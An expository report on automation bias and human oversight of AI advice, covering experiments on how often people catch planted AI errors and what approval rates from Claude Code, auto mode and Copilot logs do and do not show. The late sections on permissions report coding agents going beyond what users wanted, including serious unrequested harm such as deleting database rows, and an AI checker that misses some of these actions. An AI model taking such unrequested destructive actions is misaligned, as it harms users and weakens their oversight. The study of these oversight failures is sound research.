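In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey partly accept Moray's argument, since they too judge complacency against a standard of monitoring. But they also point to experiments in which people look at a failure and still miss it. Duley and colleagues (1997) laid the automated display over the manual task, so that people's eyes were already on the right part of the screen, but people still missed failures.

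Looking at the best rate doesn't excuse this kind of miss, because the person did look. A clerk who scrolls through every file while thinking about something else spends the full time that checking takes, c, but has a chance of catching an error, d, that is close to zero. Eye-tracking or a log of time spent on each file would make this clerk look diligent.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, made the comparison that Moray had called for. They modelled a flight simulation in which people did several tasks, one of them automated, and assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention. They then compared the strategy with the lowest penalty with data from earlier experiments. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored it in a way that carried a higher penalty. They also became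 more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson considered inconsistent with complacency. People who were starting to neglect the automation because they trusted it would presumably become less efficient.

Bagheri and Jamieson's model gave the same optimal strategy regardless of the automation's reliability, whereas under the simple formula a more accurate system needs fewer checks. Checking a more reliable system less often is therefore sensible under the formula but a fault under their model. Moray's test is only as good as its model of the ideal operator, and researchers who build different models may judge the same person differently.

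People can also choose badly because they misjudge the AI's accuracy or the harm an error does. Suppose an insurer loses an hour to each error, and a one-minute check catches 80% of errors. A clerk who believes the AI is right 99% of the time expects the check to save about half a minute per claim, so the clerk skips it. If the AI is really right 95% of the time, the check would save an average of 2.4 minutes per claim, or 1.4 minutes after subtracting the minute it takes. Over 100 claims, the insurer loses 140 minutes because the clerk skipped the check.

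Trusting an AI too much usually does more harm than trusting it too little. In Lijo's example, when an AI is wrong more than 8.5% of the time, a reviewer who underestimates its error rate by a factor of ten loses 33.5 minutes per task, while one who overestimates it by a factor of ten loses seven minutes, all in unnecessary checking. Lijo tested false confidence on an AI reviewer rather than on people. When the drafts were wrong 30% of the time and the reviewer was told 3%, a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the reviewer was told the true rate.

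Good estimates of accuracy take a lot of checking. To be 95% confident that an AI's error rate is below 0.85%, a reviewer would have to check about 352 drafts and find no errors. A reviewer who stops sooner gets no more evidence, and may take the lack of discovered errors as proof that there are none. Aerossurance describes a British track crew who walked back from a job in 2015 while trains were still running. Nothing happened, so they assumed they could do the same after lunch, and had a near miss.

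The crew agreed afterwards that complacency had played a part. Gemma Innes-Jones, in a 2012 conference paper that Aerossurance discusses, would rather ask whether people failed to see a risk or saw it and accepted it. The answer affects which remedy the insurer should choose. If the AI is right 95% of the time, accurate figures on its errors would help a clerk who thinks it is right 99% of the time, but not one who already knows the true rate and has decided it is good enough.

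Some evidence suggests that people detect more automation failures when they know how the automation's reliability depends on context. In *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004), operators who were told this detected significantly more failures in situations where people in earlier experiments had done poorly.

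*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when they were more aware of the consequences of an error. It concludes that shallow review is rational, even for a programmer who means to be careful, when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. That is true only if the consequences are as small as they feel or fall on somebody else.

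### When somebody else bears the loss

So far, L has been the insurer's loss, but the clerk decides whether to check, and the clerk's own loss may be much smaller. If the AI wrongly recommends refusing a 900-euro claim and the clerk approves the refusal, the claimant loses 900 euros, while the clerk loses perhaps ten minutes answering a complaint. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, a one-minute check that catches 80% of errors saves the claimant 36 euros on average, but it saves the clerk only 24 seconds, less time than the check takes.

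Skipping the check is rational for the clerk if the only loss counted is the ten-minute complaint, but it is negligent towards the claimant. A well-known American legal test of negligence has almost the same form as the formula for checking. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand proposed that people are negligent if they omit a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Hand's test counts the harm to the injured party, so the clerk should use the claimant's loss in the formula.

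Huang and colleagues built their model around this conflict between a worker and an institution. In their illustrative example, the AI gets a task right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. A success is worth 14 points more than a failure to the worker and 26 points more to the institution, whose score subtracts only 30% of the worker's effort. A worker might need 2.5 points of effort to do the task by hand, and might catch only 23% of the AI's errors even with the fullest check.

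That check would take 1 point from the worker's payoff and save 0.65, so the worker hands the task to the AI and doesn't check. The worker has no bias towards automation and makes no mistake in doing this, which raises the worker's payoff from 2.0 points to 3.1 but lowers the institution's from 6.75 to 4.9. The same check would have taken 0.3 points from the institution's payoff and saved 1.5.

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) reaches a similar result for people who can gather more evidence after seeing an AI's advice. If they weigh decision quality against effort, the advice can lead them to make worse final decisions than they would have made without it. They are still better off, because they value the saved effort more than the lost quality. But a patient or claimant who gets the worse decision doesn't benefit from the saved effort.

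An institution can try to bring the worker's loss closer to its own. Huang and colleagues find that rewarding visible checking leads more workers to check and shrinks the range of workers whose output gets worse with AI. A penalty for overriding the AI would have the opposite effect, because it gives the clerk less reason to catch errors. But the insurer can more easily see how long a clerk keeps a file open than how well the clerk reads it, and a reward for time spent would also go to a clerk who looks at the error and misses it.

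## Controlled experiments in which the AI advice is wrong by design

The insurer needs the detection rate to work out whether a check is worth its cost. Researchers measure this rate in experiments where they decide beforehand which advice will be wrong. They know the right answer in every case, so they can fill in the table of outcomes that the insurer's log leaves mostly blank. They can also change one thing at a time, such as the deadline or the pay, and see whether people catch more errors.

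### Automation that fails while people are busy

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran the 1993 experiment on complacency that Moray and Inagaki criticised. People who were not pilots used a simple flight simulation, keeping a target centred with a joystick and managing the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. When the automation missed a fault, the participant was supposed to step in. Participants whose automation had constant reliability caught 33% of these failures, while those whose automation switched between high and low reliability caught 82%.

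People caught nearly every failure when they had nothing else to do, so the gauges weren't hard to read. A clerk who spots every forgery in a quiet test room may therefore miss many of them during ordinary work, when they also have to answer the phone.

The automation in that experiment failed repeatedly, which reminded people that it could. In *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996), the automation failed only once per session. People with other tasks were again more likely to miss the failure than people who only watched, and they were more likely to miss it late in the session than early on. This design is closer to the insurer's situation, where errors are rare. But with one failure per session, researchers can measure what share of people caught it but can't tell how reliably any one person would catch the next.

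### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

In the flight simulation, people made errors of omission because nothing alerted them to the fault. More recent experiments mostly test errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used questions with an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

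In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such questions in a laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone, and the other 238 could open a chat window and consult OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half the questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short justification.

People opened the chat on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. Their detection rate was therefore 20.2% and their false rejection rate 7.3%, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. They were slightly able to tell right answers from wrong ones, but very reluctant to reject either.

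| | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot available | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, its answer right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, its answer wrong | 31.5% |

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny. Even so, averaged over questions where the chatbot was right and questions where it was wrong, people with the chatbot got about 51% right, five points more than people without it. The chatbot could still help overall because it was wrong half the time, and people on their own were wrong more often than that.

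The 79.8% also overstates how many errors the chatbot caused, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. The chatbot's wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 points across all questions, including those on which people never opened the chat. If the chatbot made no difference to those, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the questions where people did open it. So of every 100 wrong answers that people looked at, they accepted about 80, but they would have avoided only about 27 of those errors without the chatbot. This is a rough estimate, because people chose when to open the chat and may have done so on the questions they found hardest.

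In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people followed wrong advice about as often under a deadline as without one. The 485 participants had either unlimited time or 30 seconds per question. Accuracy without the chatbot fell from 46.9% with unlimited time to 32.6% under the deadline. People who consulted the chatbot followed 74.6% of its wrong answers with unlimited time and 72.3% under the deadline. They followed 80.3% of its right answers with unlimited time and 67.4% under the deadline, though Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the deadline changed how selectively people followed its advice.

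Money and feedback made a bigger difference. In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned straight after each question whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers and followed 92.2% of its right ones, compared with 20.0% and 87.6% in the group without pay or feedback. Their d′ was about 1.2, against 0.3 in the other group, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

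The same people got both the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which was responsible. This matters to the insurer, which could pay a bonus for accuracy on audited claims but can't tell a clerk within seconds whether a decision was right.

Even the group given pay and feedback did worse with a wrong chatbot than without one. They answered 45.5% of questions correctly when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a question where they had no chatbot, a gap of 19 points. In the other group, the gap was 12 points (30.7% against 42.4%). Pay and feedback raised accuracy everywhere, but more on the question that people answered alone.

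### Physicians and pathologists

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group got suggestions without errors, while the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's suggestions. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

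AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, reports that three of the six cases contained errors, and that diagnostic scores averaged 73.3% with the flawed suggestions and 84.9% with the error-free ones. It gives the reduction as 14 points, which is presumably a statistically adjusted figure, since the two averages differ by 11.6 points.

Both groups had access to AI, although the newsletter attributes the reduction to "AI exposure". The gap between the groups combines any harm from flawed suggestions in one with any help from correct suggestions in the other. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with flawed suggestions did worse than they would have done with none.

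The gap understates the errors' effect in one respect, because half of the cases had no errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, they differed by about 23 points on the three flawed cases. The trial was also small. Its registration, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, and six more physicians could have shifted the averages noticeably.

AI-Rx concludes from the result that the problem isn't education. The trial shows that physicians can be vulnerable after 20 hours of training, but all the participants had taken that training. Untrained physicians might have done just as badly or much worse.

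A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a remedy. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians judged six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. One group also got a two-part nudge, a prompt meant to influence behaviour without restricting choice. One part was a cue about ChatGPT intended to set the physicians' expectations.

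This design can distinguish a nudge that makes physicians more discerning from one that makes them distrust all recommendations. Both would help on the three flawed cases, but general distrust would hurt on the three sound ones. An overall score would obscure this difference. It would also make distrust look more useful than it would be in a clinic with fewer errors, because half of the recommendations in the experiment were flawed. If one recommendation in twenty were wrong, a physician who became more suspicious of all of them would have 19 chances to reject good advice for every chance to catch an error.

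Rosbach and colleagues asked pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images of tissue, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The rate at which wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement was 7%. In the chatbot experiment, people followed 79.8% of wrong answers. This comparison can make specialists who commit to an answer first seem much harder to mislead, but the two figures count different things. The 7% leaves out every case in which the pathologist was already wrong and the AI failed to correct the mistake, while the 79.8% includes people who would have been wrong anyway.

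The ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed are a fairer comparison. In those, people who began with the right answer gave it up 20% of the time when the AI disagreed. The pathologists still look more resistant to wrong advice, though the tasks differed in difficulty and in how far the advice was from the right answer.

### Confidence when the AI is wrong

If reviewers knew when they were unsure, they could pass difficult cases to someone else, as the clerk might send an odd claim to a fraud specialist. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to admit that they don't know.

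In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got nearly all of these questions wrong. In the first experiment, people without the AI declined 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. In a replication that used prepared wrong answers, the rates were 44% without the AI and 3% with it.

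In the second experiment, 812 people rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Among those who had nothing at stake, people without the AI averaged 29.6 and got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy, while people with the AI averaged 75.9 and got 10% right.

Other groups earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. With those stakes, people asked for advice slightly less often and got 17% right instead of 10%. But they still declined only 2% of the questions, and their average confidence was 73.5. They lost about six cents per question, and would have lost nothing if they had declined all six questions.

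Marcoccia and colleagues wondered whether people had forgotten about the money, so in the third experiment they displayed a reminder with every question. With the reminder, people who had the AI declined 8% of the questions, compared with 2% when no money was at stake. People who had neither the AI nor any money at stake declined 32%.

In the fourth experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as the recommendation does on the clerk's screen. Without stakes, people declined to answer 1% of the questions when they saw the AI's answer and 35% when they had no AI. A clerk might likewise refer fewer claims to specialists after the insurer installs its system. The manager could take that as a sign that the system had correctly resolved the clerk's doubts.

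Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, since the tool was nearly always wrong. But participants didn't know that, and those used to chatbots that usually get such questions right had a reason to believe this one. The researchers also tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, which failed on the hardest questions but were frequently right on the others. Participants' confidence may have been reasonable for chatbots in general but badly wrong for the one in the experiment. Still, they had a way to protect themselves, and the prospect of losing money made them little more likely to use it.

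Shaw and Nave also found that people with AI were more confident than those working alone, averaging 77.0% compared with 65.3%. The number of questions with a wrong chatbot answer varied by chance from person to person, and people given more wrong answers weren't significantly less confident.

Their third experiment measured people's confidence after every question, before they learned whether they were right. Confidence was no lower when the chatbot had been wrong than when it had been right. Still, among people with access to the chatbot, each extra ten points of confidence was associated with 22% higher odds of a right answer, so an insurer could use such ratings to decide which claims to audit first.

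An organization couldn't rely on clerks' confidence ratings to show that its AI system had got worse. If an update doubled the error rate, clerks might report the same confidence as before. An experiment with seven questions gives people little opportunity to notice that the advice is bad, and clerks who work with a system for months might do better. But they would need to find out about its mistakes, and most approval queues don't provide that feedback.

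### A higher score with fewer errors caught

Experimenters often summarise their results as a single score, which can improve even when people catch fewer errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. All had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Each saw 16 real listings with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Three car experts had determined the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on 75% of them.

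One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. A second group also saw two further verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications, along with written explanations. A third group saw the extra verdicts without explanations, and a fourth saw an explanation without the extra verdicts. The main measure was "appropriate reliance", which in a yes-or-no task like this one is the share of final decisions that are right, although the name suggests a measure of how well people tell good advice from bad.

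| | Overall verdict only | Extra verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate reliance | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Right advice followed | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 43.8% | 35.4% |

Appropriate reliance rose by five points because people agreed with the AI more often, and the AI was usually right. Their ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones, measured by d′, hardly changed, at about 0.3 with the verdict alone and 0.4 with everything. Their reluctance to reject, measured by c, rose from about 0.3 to 0.6. Someone who accepted every verdict without looking at a listing would have scored 75%, higher than the average in any of the four groups.

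In every 100 decisions, the group shown the fuller display, with extra verdicts and explanations, made about seven fewer detrimental overrides but accepted two more errors. If accepting an error is more than 3.6 times as harmful as a detrimental override, the fuller display does more harm than good, despite the higher score. The fuller display would also lower the score if people behaved the same way with an AI that was right less than about 47% of the time.

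The decline in overrides of wrong advice is less certain than the rise in agreement with right advice. Each person saw only about four wrong verdicts, and the four groups did not differ significantly in how they handled them. When Mishra and colleagues combined the groups, they found that showing the extra verdicts significantly lowered overrides of wrong advice, from 41.9% to 35.8% (p = 0.04). Explanations made people follow more right advice but had no measurable effect on overrides of wrong advice.

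The extra verdicts only affected behaviour when they agreed with each other. On those listings, people overrode 25.0% of the wrong advice if they could see the agreement and 37.5% if they couldn't. When the photographs and the specifications supported different conclusions, people overrode wrong advice about equally often with the extra verdicts (46.7%) and without them (46.2%). Agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had made the AI right on 75% of listings whether or not the verdicts agreed. The verdicts were also not really independent opinions, since they all came from the same model.

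An insurer might display three green ticks beside a claim, one each for the form, the photographs and the customer's history. If a single model produced all three, the clerk could easily mistake them for separate checks.

Written explanations had a similar effect in a screening experiment by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. 228 evaluators decided which of 48 early-stage innovations should go forward. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The researchers judged the decisions against experts' in-depth evaluations rather than planted errors. Both groups with AI made better decisions than people working alone. Adding the rationale made evaluators more likely to comply with the AI but didn't improve their decisions further, so comparing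 acceptance rates would have wrongly suggested that the rationale helped.

### The same mistake from a person

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that results like these are not evidence that people are especially susceptible to errors from machines. Wrong information from any source harms reasoning, they say, so a fair test must include people who get the same error from a human. A physician might follow a colleague's wrong diagnosis just as readily as ChatGPT's. Neither the trial of AI-trained physicians nor the experiments with riddles and film questions included a group with a human adviser. They show that wrong AI advice misleads people, but not whether the same advice would mislead them less if it came from a human.

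Some evidence supports the objection. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 people in which a misleading article affected people's reasoning whether it was attributed to a human or an AI. An AI wrote all the articles, so only the label differed. A warning that lowered people's trust in AI-generated information did not significantly reduce the article's influence.

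*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) found a limited difference between guidance labelled as human and guidance labelled as AI. In the experiment, 295 people judged whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated, with guidance that was right half of the time. Among people told the guidance came from an AI, those with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at telling real faces from artificial ones. Trust in humans made no difference among those told it came from humans.

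Pearson and colleagues suggest that AI guidance may be uniquely able to bias people, but their result doesn't establish that guidance labelled as AI did more harm on average than the same guidance labelled as human. The result concerns which people did worse under each label, and people who like AI may differ in other ways from people who don't.

Marcoccia and colleagues indirectly compare AI advice with human advice. They note that people usually give other people's advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards it, whereas people in the film experiments switched from "I don't know" to whatever the AI told them. The difference might come from the source of the advice or from the task. Few people have an opinion about the colour of an animated turtle, so participants had few answers of their own to defend. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people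 did have a prior answer, and they usually kept it when the AI contradicted them.

Some wrong answers also convince people who have never seen the AI's advice. Berger and colleagues found that when one person was right and the AI was wrong, a second person working independently agreed with the first only 47% of the time and otherwise made the same mistake as the AI. A reviewer who accepts such an error may therefore have been misled as much by the case itself as by the AI's advice.

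The number of accepted errors is the same whether or not people would have followed the same wrong advice from a colleague. If a clerk pays 30 forged claims on the AI's recommendation, the insurer has lost the money either way. Whether the source of the advice makes a difference matters when the insurer chooses a remedy. If people accept wrong advice as readily from a human as from an AI, warnings about AI are unlikely to help much, and replacing the system with a human adviser would help only if that adviser made fewer or less costly mistakes.

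### Error rates, stakes and unfamiliar tasks

The insurer can't use the detection rates from these experiments as estimates for its own clerks because the conditions are too different, including how often the advice was wrong.

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | What a wrong decision cost the person |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | About half | Nothing, or a missed bonus of 20 cents and a lottery entry |
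| Qazi and colleagues, group with flawed suggestions | Half | No real patient was at risk |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Nearly all | Nothing, or 10 cents |
| Mishra and colleagues | A quarter | Nothing, since pay was fixed |

Researchers make errors common so that they can measure detection with a manageable number of people. If the AI had been wrong only 5% of the time, Mishra and colleagues would have needed about five times as many listings to collect the same number of wrong verdicts. But when errors are rare, people may stop looking for them, as the flight simulation experiments suggest, and may also have good reason to check less. Both would make the detection rate lower in the insurer's office than in the laboratory, though by how much is unknown.

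Some figures would be very different at a realistic error rate, even if people behaved the same way. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and about 73% of overrides were corrective. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time and the detection and false rejection rates stayed the same, only 13% of overrides would be corrective, and people would accept 40 of the 50 wrong recommendations in every 1,000.

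Low stakes probably make people less careful. Ten or twenty cents changed behaviour somewhat, at least when people also got feedback or could decline to answer, but nobody knows how much more a reprimand or a lawsuit would change it. Experimenters also can't easily reproduce the clerk's conflict of interest, where the claimant bears most of the loss. In these experiments, the bonuses and penalties went to the person making the decision, who therefore had a more direct reason to check than many clerks have.

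Most of the people in these experiments were also new to the task and to the AI. Some knowledge of the subject seems to help, since the used-car buyers who knew more about cars were more likely to override wrong advice. Experiments with riddles or film questions cannot measure what people learn about a system by working with it. A clerk who has handled thousands of claims may have learned that the system misreads handwritten invoices, and may check those and little else.

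Experience could also make clerks worse at catching errors. A clerk who has approved recommendations every day for two years and rarely heard of a mistake may have stopped opening the files. These experiments were too short to show which of the two effects is stronger. The people judging used cars took a median of 17 minutes, including the questionnaires.

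## Acceptance rates recorded in working systems

Unlike short experiments, logs from working systems cover people who have used the same AI for months, on work whose results affect them. But the logs rarely record whether a recommendation was right, so their acceptance rates are ambiguous.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code is an agent that carries out tasks in many steps. In manual mode, it asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August, the figure was 97%. Both figures come from articles about "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks risky actions in place of the user.

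Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click reflexively, although it says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Suppose one command in 100 deserves rejection. Users who read every prompt, stop every bad command and reject 2% of the good ones would approve 97%, and so would users who reject 3% of prompts at random. Someone who judged every command perfectly would approve 99%, so 97% isn't too high for careful reviewers.

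The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. The share of prompts that users rejected fell by more than half, perhaps because people got tired of reading them or because newer models proposed fewer bad commands. The mix of users may also have changed.

In interviews with software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one participant described approving repeated prompts without looking at them closely, while others said they read the agent's requests before deciding. An average approval rate of 97% could include both kinds of user. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands is much better evidence of careless approval than its logs are.

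### Why users reject more plans than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. Anthropic cites the lower rejection rate for commands, 3%, as evidence that people scrutinise plans more. They may, but a plan also contains more to object to. If each plan involved 16 separate choices and users had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each, they would reject 39% of plans while scrutinising each choice no more than a single command.

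A programmer may also turn down a sound plan because they would organise the code differently, but few people care much how an agent lists the files in a folder. Changing a plan also takes little work, because nobody has built anything yet.

People reject finished work for reasons other than error, too. Programmers usually propose a change to a shared project as a "pull request", which someone else reviews and then merges or rejects. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that projects on GitHub accepted 83.8% of pull requests made with an AI agent and 91.0% of those written by people. Most rejections of the agents' work were for reasons to do with the project, such as another developer having already made the change. Counting every rejection as a detected error would overstate how many mistakes reviewers found.

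The 39% shows that Claude Code's users don't approve everything they are shown, but they may not read commands with the same care. As *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out, researchers have studied code review and permission prompts separately, so there is little evidence on whether people who are careful with one are also careful with the other.

### Standing permissions

The 97% covers only the prompts that appear. Claude Code shows no prompt before reading or searching files, and users can turn off prompts for other actions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Many of these rules are very broad. For example, a rule that allows anything run through Python allows almost any command in practice. Anthropic also found that 62% of users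 had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

Standing permissions change the acceptance rate even when people's judgement stays the same. Suppose a user gets 100 prompts, approves the 80 that only run tests, and rejects three of the other 20. The acceptance rate is 97%. If the user had already clicked "don't ask again" for tests, only the other 20 prompts would have appeared, and the same decisions would give a rate of 85%. Users who switch off every prompt aren't counted, so the rate doesn't measure how many actions go ahead without a check.

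Writing rules in advance may also protect people less than deciding case by case. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people approved an agent's actions one at a time and others wrote standing rules. In the initial sample of 94 people, those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (actions beyond what the agent should have done). Only 16 people wrote rules, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 40 points.

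### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

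Anthropic suggests that experienced users have stopped approving each step and instead watch the agent and interrupt when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and a log of approvals alone would not show it. But users who have switched off prompts can no longer object by rejecting one, so they would interrupt more even if they objected no more often than before. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

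Not every interruption means the user detected an error, and the same is true of rejected plans. In 32% of cases, users interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7%, because they already had enough help to continue alone.

One set of figures, covering Anthropic's own staff, pairs human intervention with results. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, so people had good reason to step in less. Without the success rate, a manager could have mistaken the drop in interventions for declining attention.

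People may also approve commands freely because they plan to correct the result. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on 50.2% of turns. Anyone who looked only at permission prompts would miss most of this supervision. However, correcting an agent afterwards works only if its action can be undone, and a user may not be able to recover a deleted database.

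How much people supervise an AI doesn't show how well they supervise it, either. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. Some kept sending instructions and approving actions while paying attention only to whether the final result worked. The researchers found no single behaviour that consistently indicated good or bad oversight.

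### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared harm under manual approval and auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded how much harm each session's actions did and how explicitly the user had asked for those actions. Serious harm meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a working company database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

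These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many manual and automatic sessions the pipeline flagged. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and ten of each involved serious harm. If the pipeline flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe.

Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm. The opposite bias is also possible, since people may use auto mode for longer tasks, which give the agent more chances to do damage.

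Anthropic has an obvious interest in the result, which it published when it made auto mode the default. It has also published less flattering figures. In the March test, auto mode's checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

The comparison therefore can't show which mode is safer. It does show that serious harm sometimes occurs under manual approval, either because a person approves the command or because a standing rule lets it run without a prompt.

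### Acceptance as a measure of usefulness

Companies also use acceptance rates to judge how useful an AI's suggestions are. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) matched survey answers from 2,047 users of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, to their usage records. Users accepted 27% of suggestions. The acceptance rate was a better predictor of how productive users felt than any other measure the researchers tried, including how often accepted code was still unchanged up to ten minutes later.

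The correlation was only 0.24, so acceptance accounted for about 6% of the variation in how productive people felt. The survey also didn't test whether the code worked, and a programmer who accepts a faulty suggestion without noticing the fault may still feel productive.

The gap between Copilot's 27% and Claude Code's 97% doesn't mean people check Copilot's suggestions more carefully. A programmer can reject a Copilot suggestion by continuing to type, but rejecting a Claude Code command holds up the task. Copilot's suggestions are also predictions of what the programmer wants to write next, so programmers may reject correct code because they wanted something else.

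A single tool's acceptance rate can differ depending on whether it is measured in suggestions or lines of code. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers at the software company accepted 33% of Copilot's suggestions but only 20% of its suggested lines. If both figures cover the same suggestions, the accepted ones were on average about half as long as the rejected ones.

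### What happens to accepted code

A programmer may accept code just to try it out. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), every developer reported having to modify AI-generated code, and 75% said they read every line of it. Much of their checking came after acceptance, so an acceptance rate would have made them look less careful than they were.

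Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, tracked what 1,141 developers did with suggestions after accepting them. The developers abandoned 31% of these suggestions within 15 minutes. Most suggestions ended up either almost intact or completely deleted. The data cover only suggestions whose later edits the researchers could trace, so the abandonment rate for all accepted suggestions may be lower.

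An organisation could therefore count the code that survives instead of the code that people accept, although code can also survive because nobody checks it. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of the code that agents produced ended up in a commit, a saved version of the project. They separated "collaborative" sessions, in which the person and the agent both wrote code, from "vibe coding", in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the person committed.

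| | Collaborative | Vibe coding |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the agent's code that reached a commit | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Security flaws introduced per 1,000 committed lines | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Baumann and colleagues write that the higher survival rate in vibe coding may reflect better output or less scrutiny. The security flaws are evidence against better output, at least on security. But the two kinds of session may have involved different kinds of program, and the researchers counted flaws with an automatic scanner, which can raise false alarms and miss real flaws.

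Researchers disagree about whether merged code from agents survives longer than human code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much the answer depends on the method, using 854,139 lines of code from 215 projects. For Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, 15 of 22 analyses found that its code was changed sooner than human code. Those analyses treated each line as independent evidence, although one edit often changes many lines. Once the researchers allowed for this, only three analyses found a difference, no more than chance would produce. Code from agents that people supervise more closely, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code.

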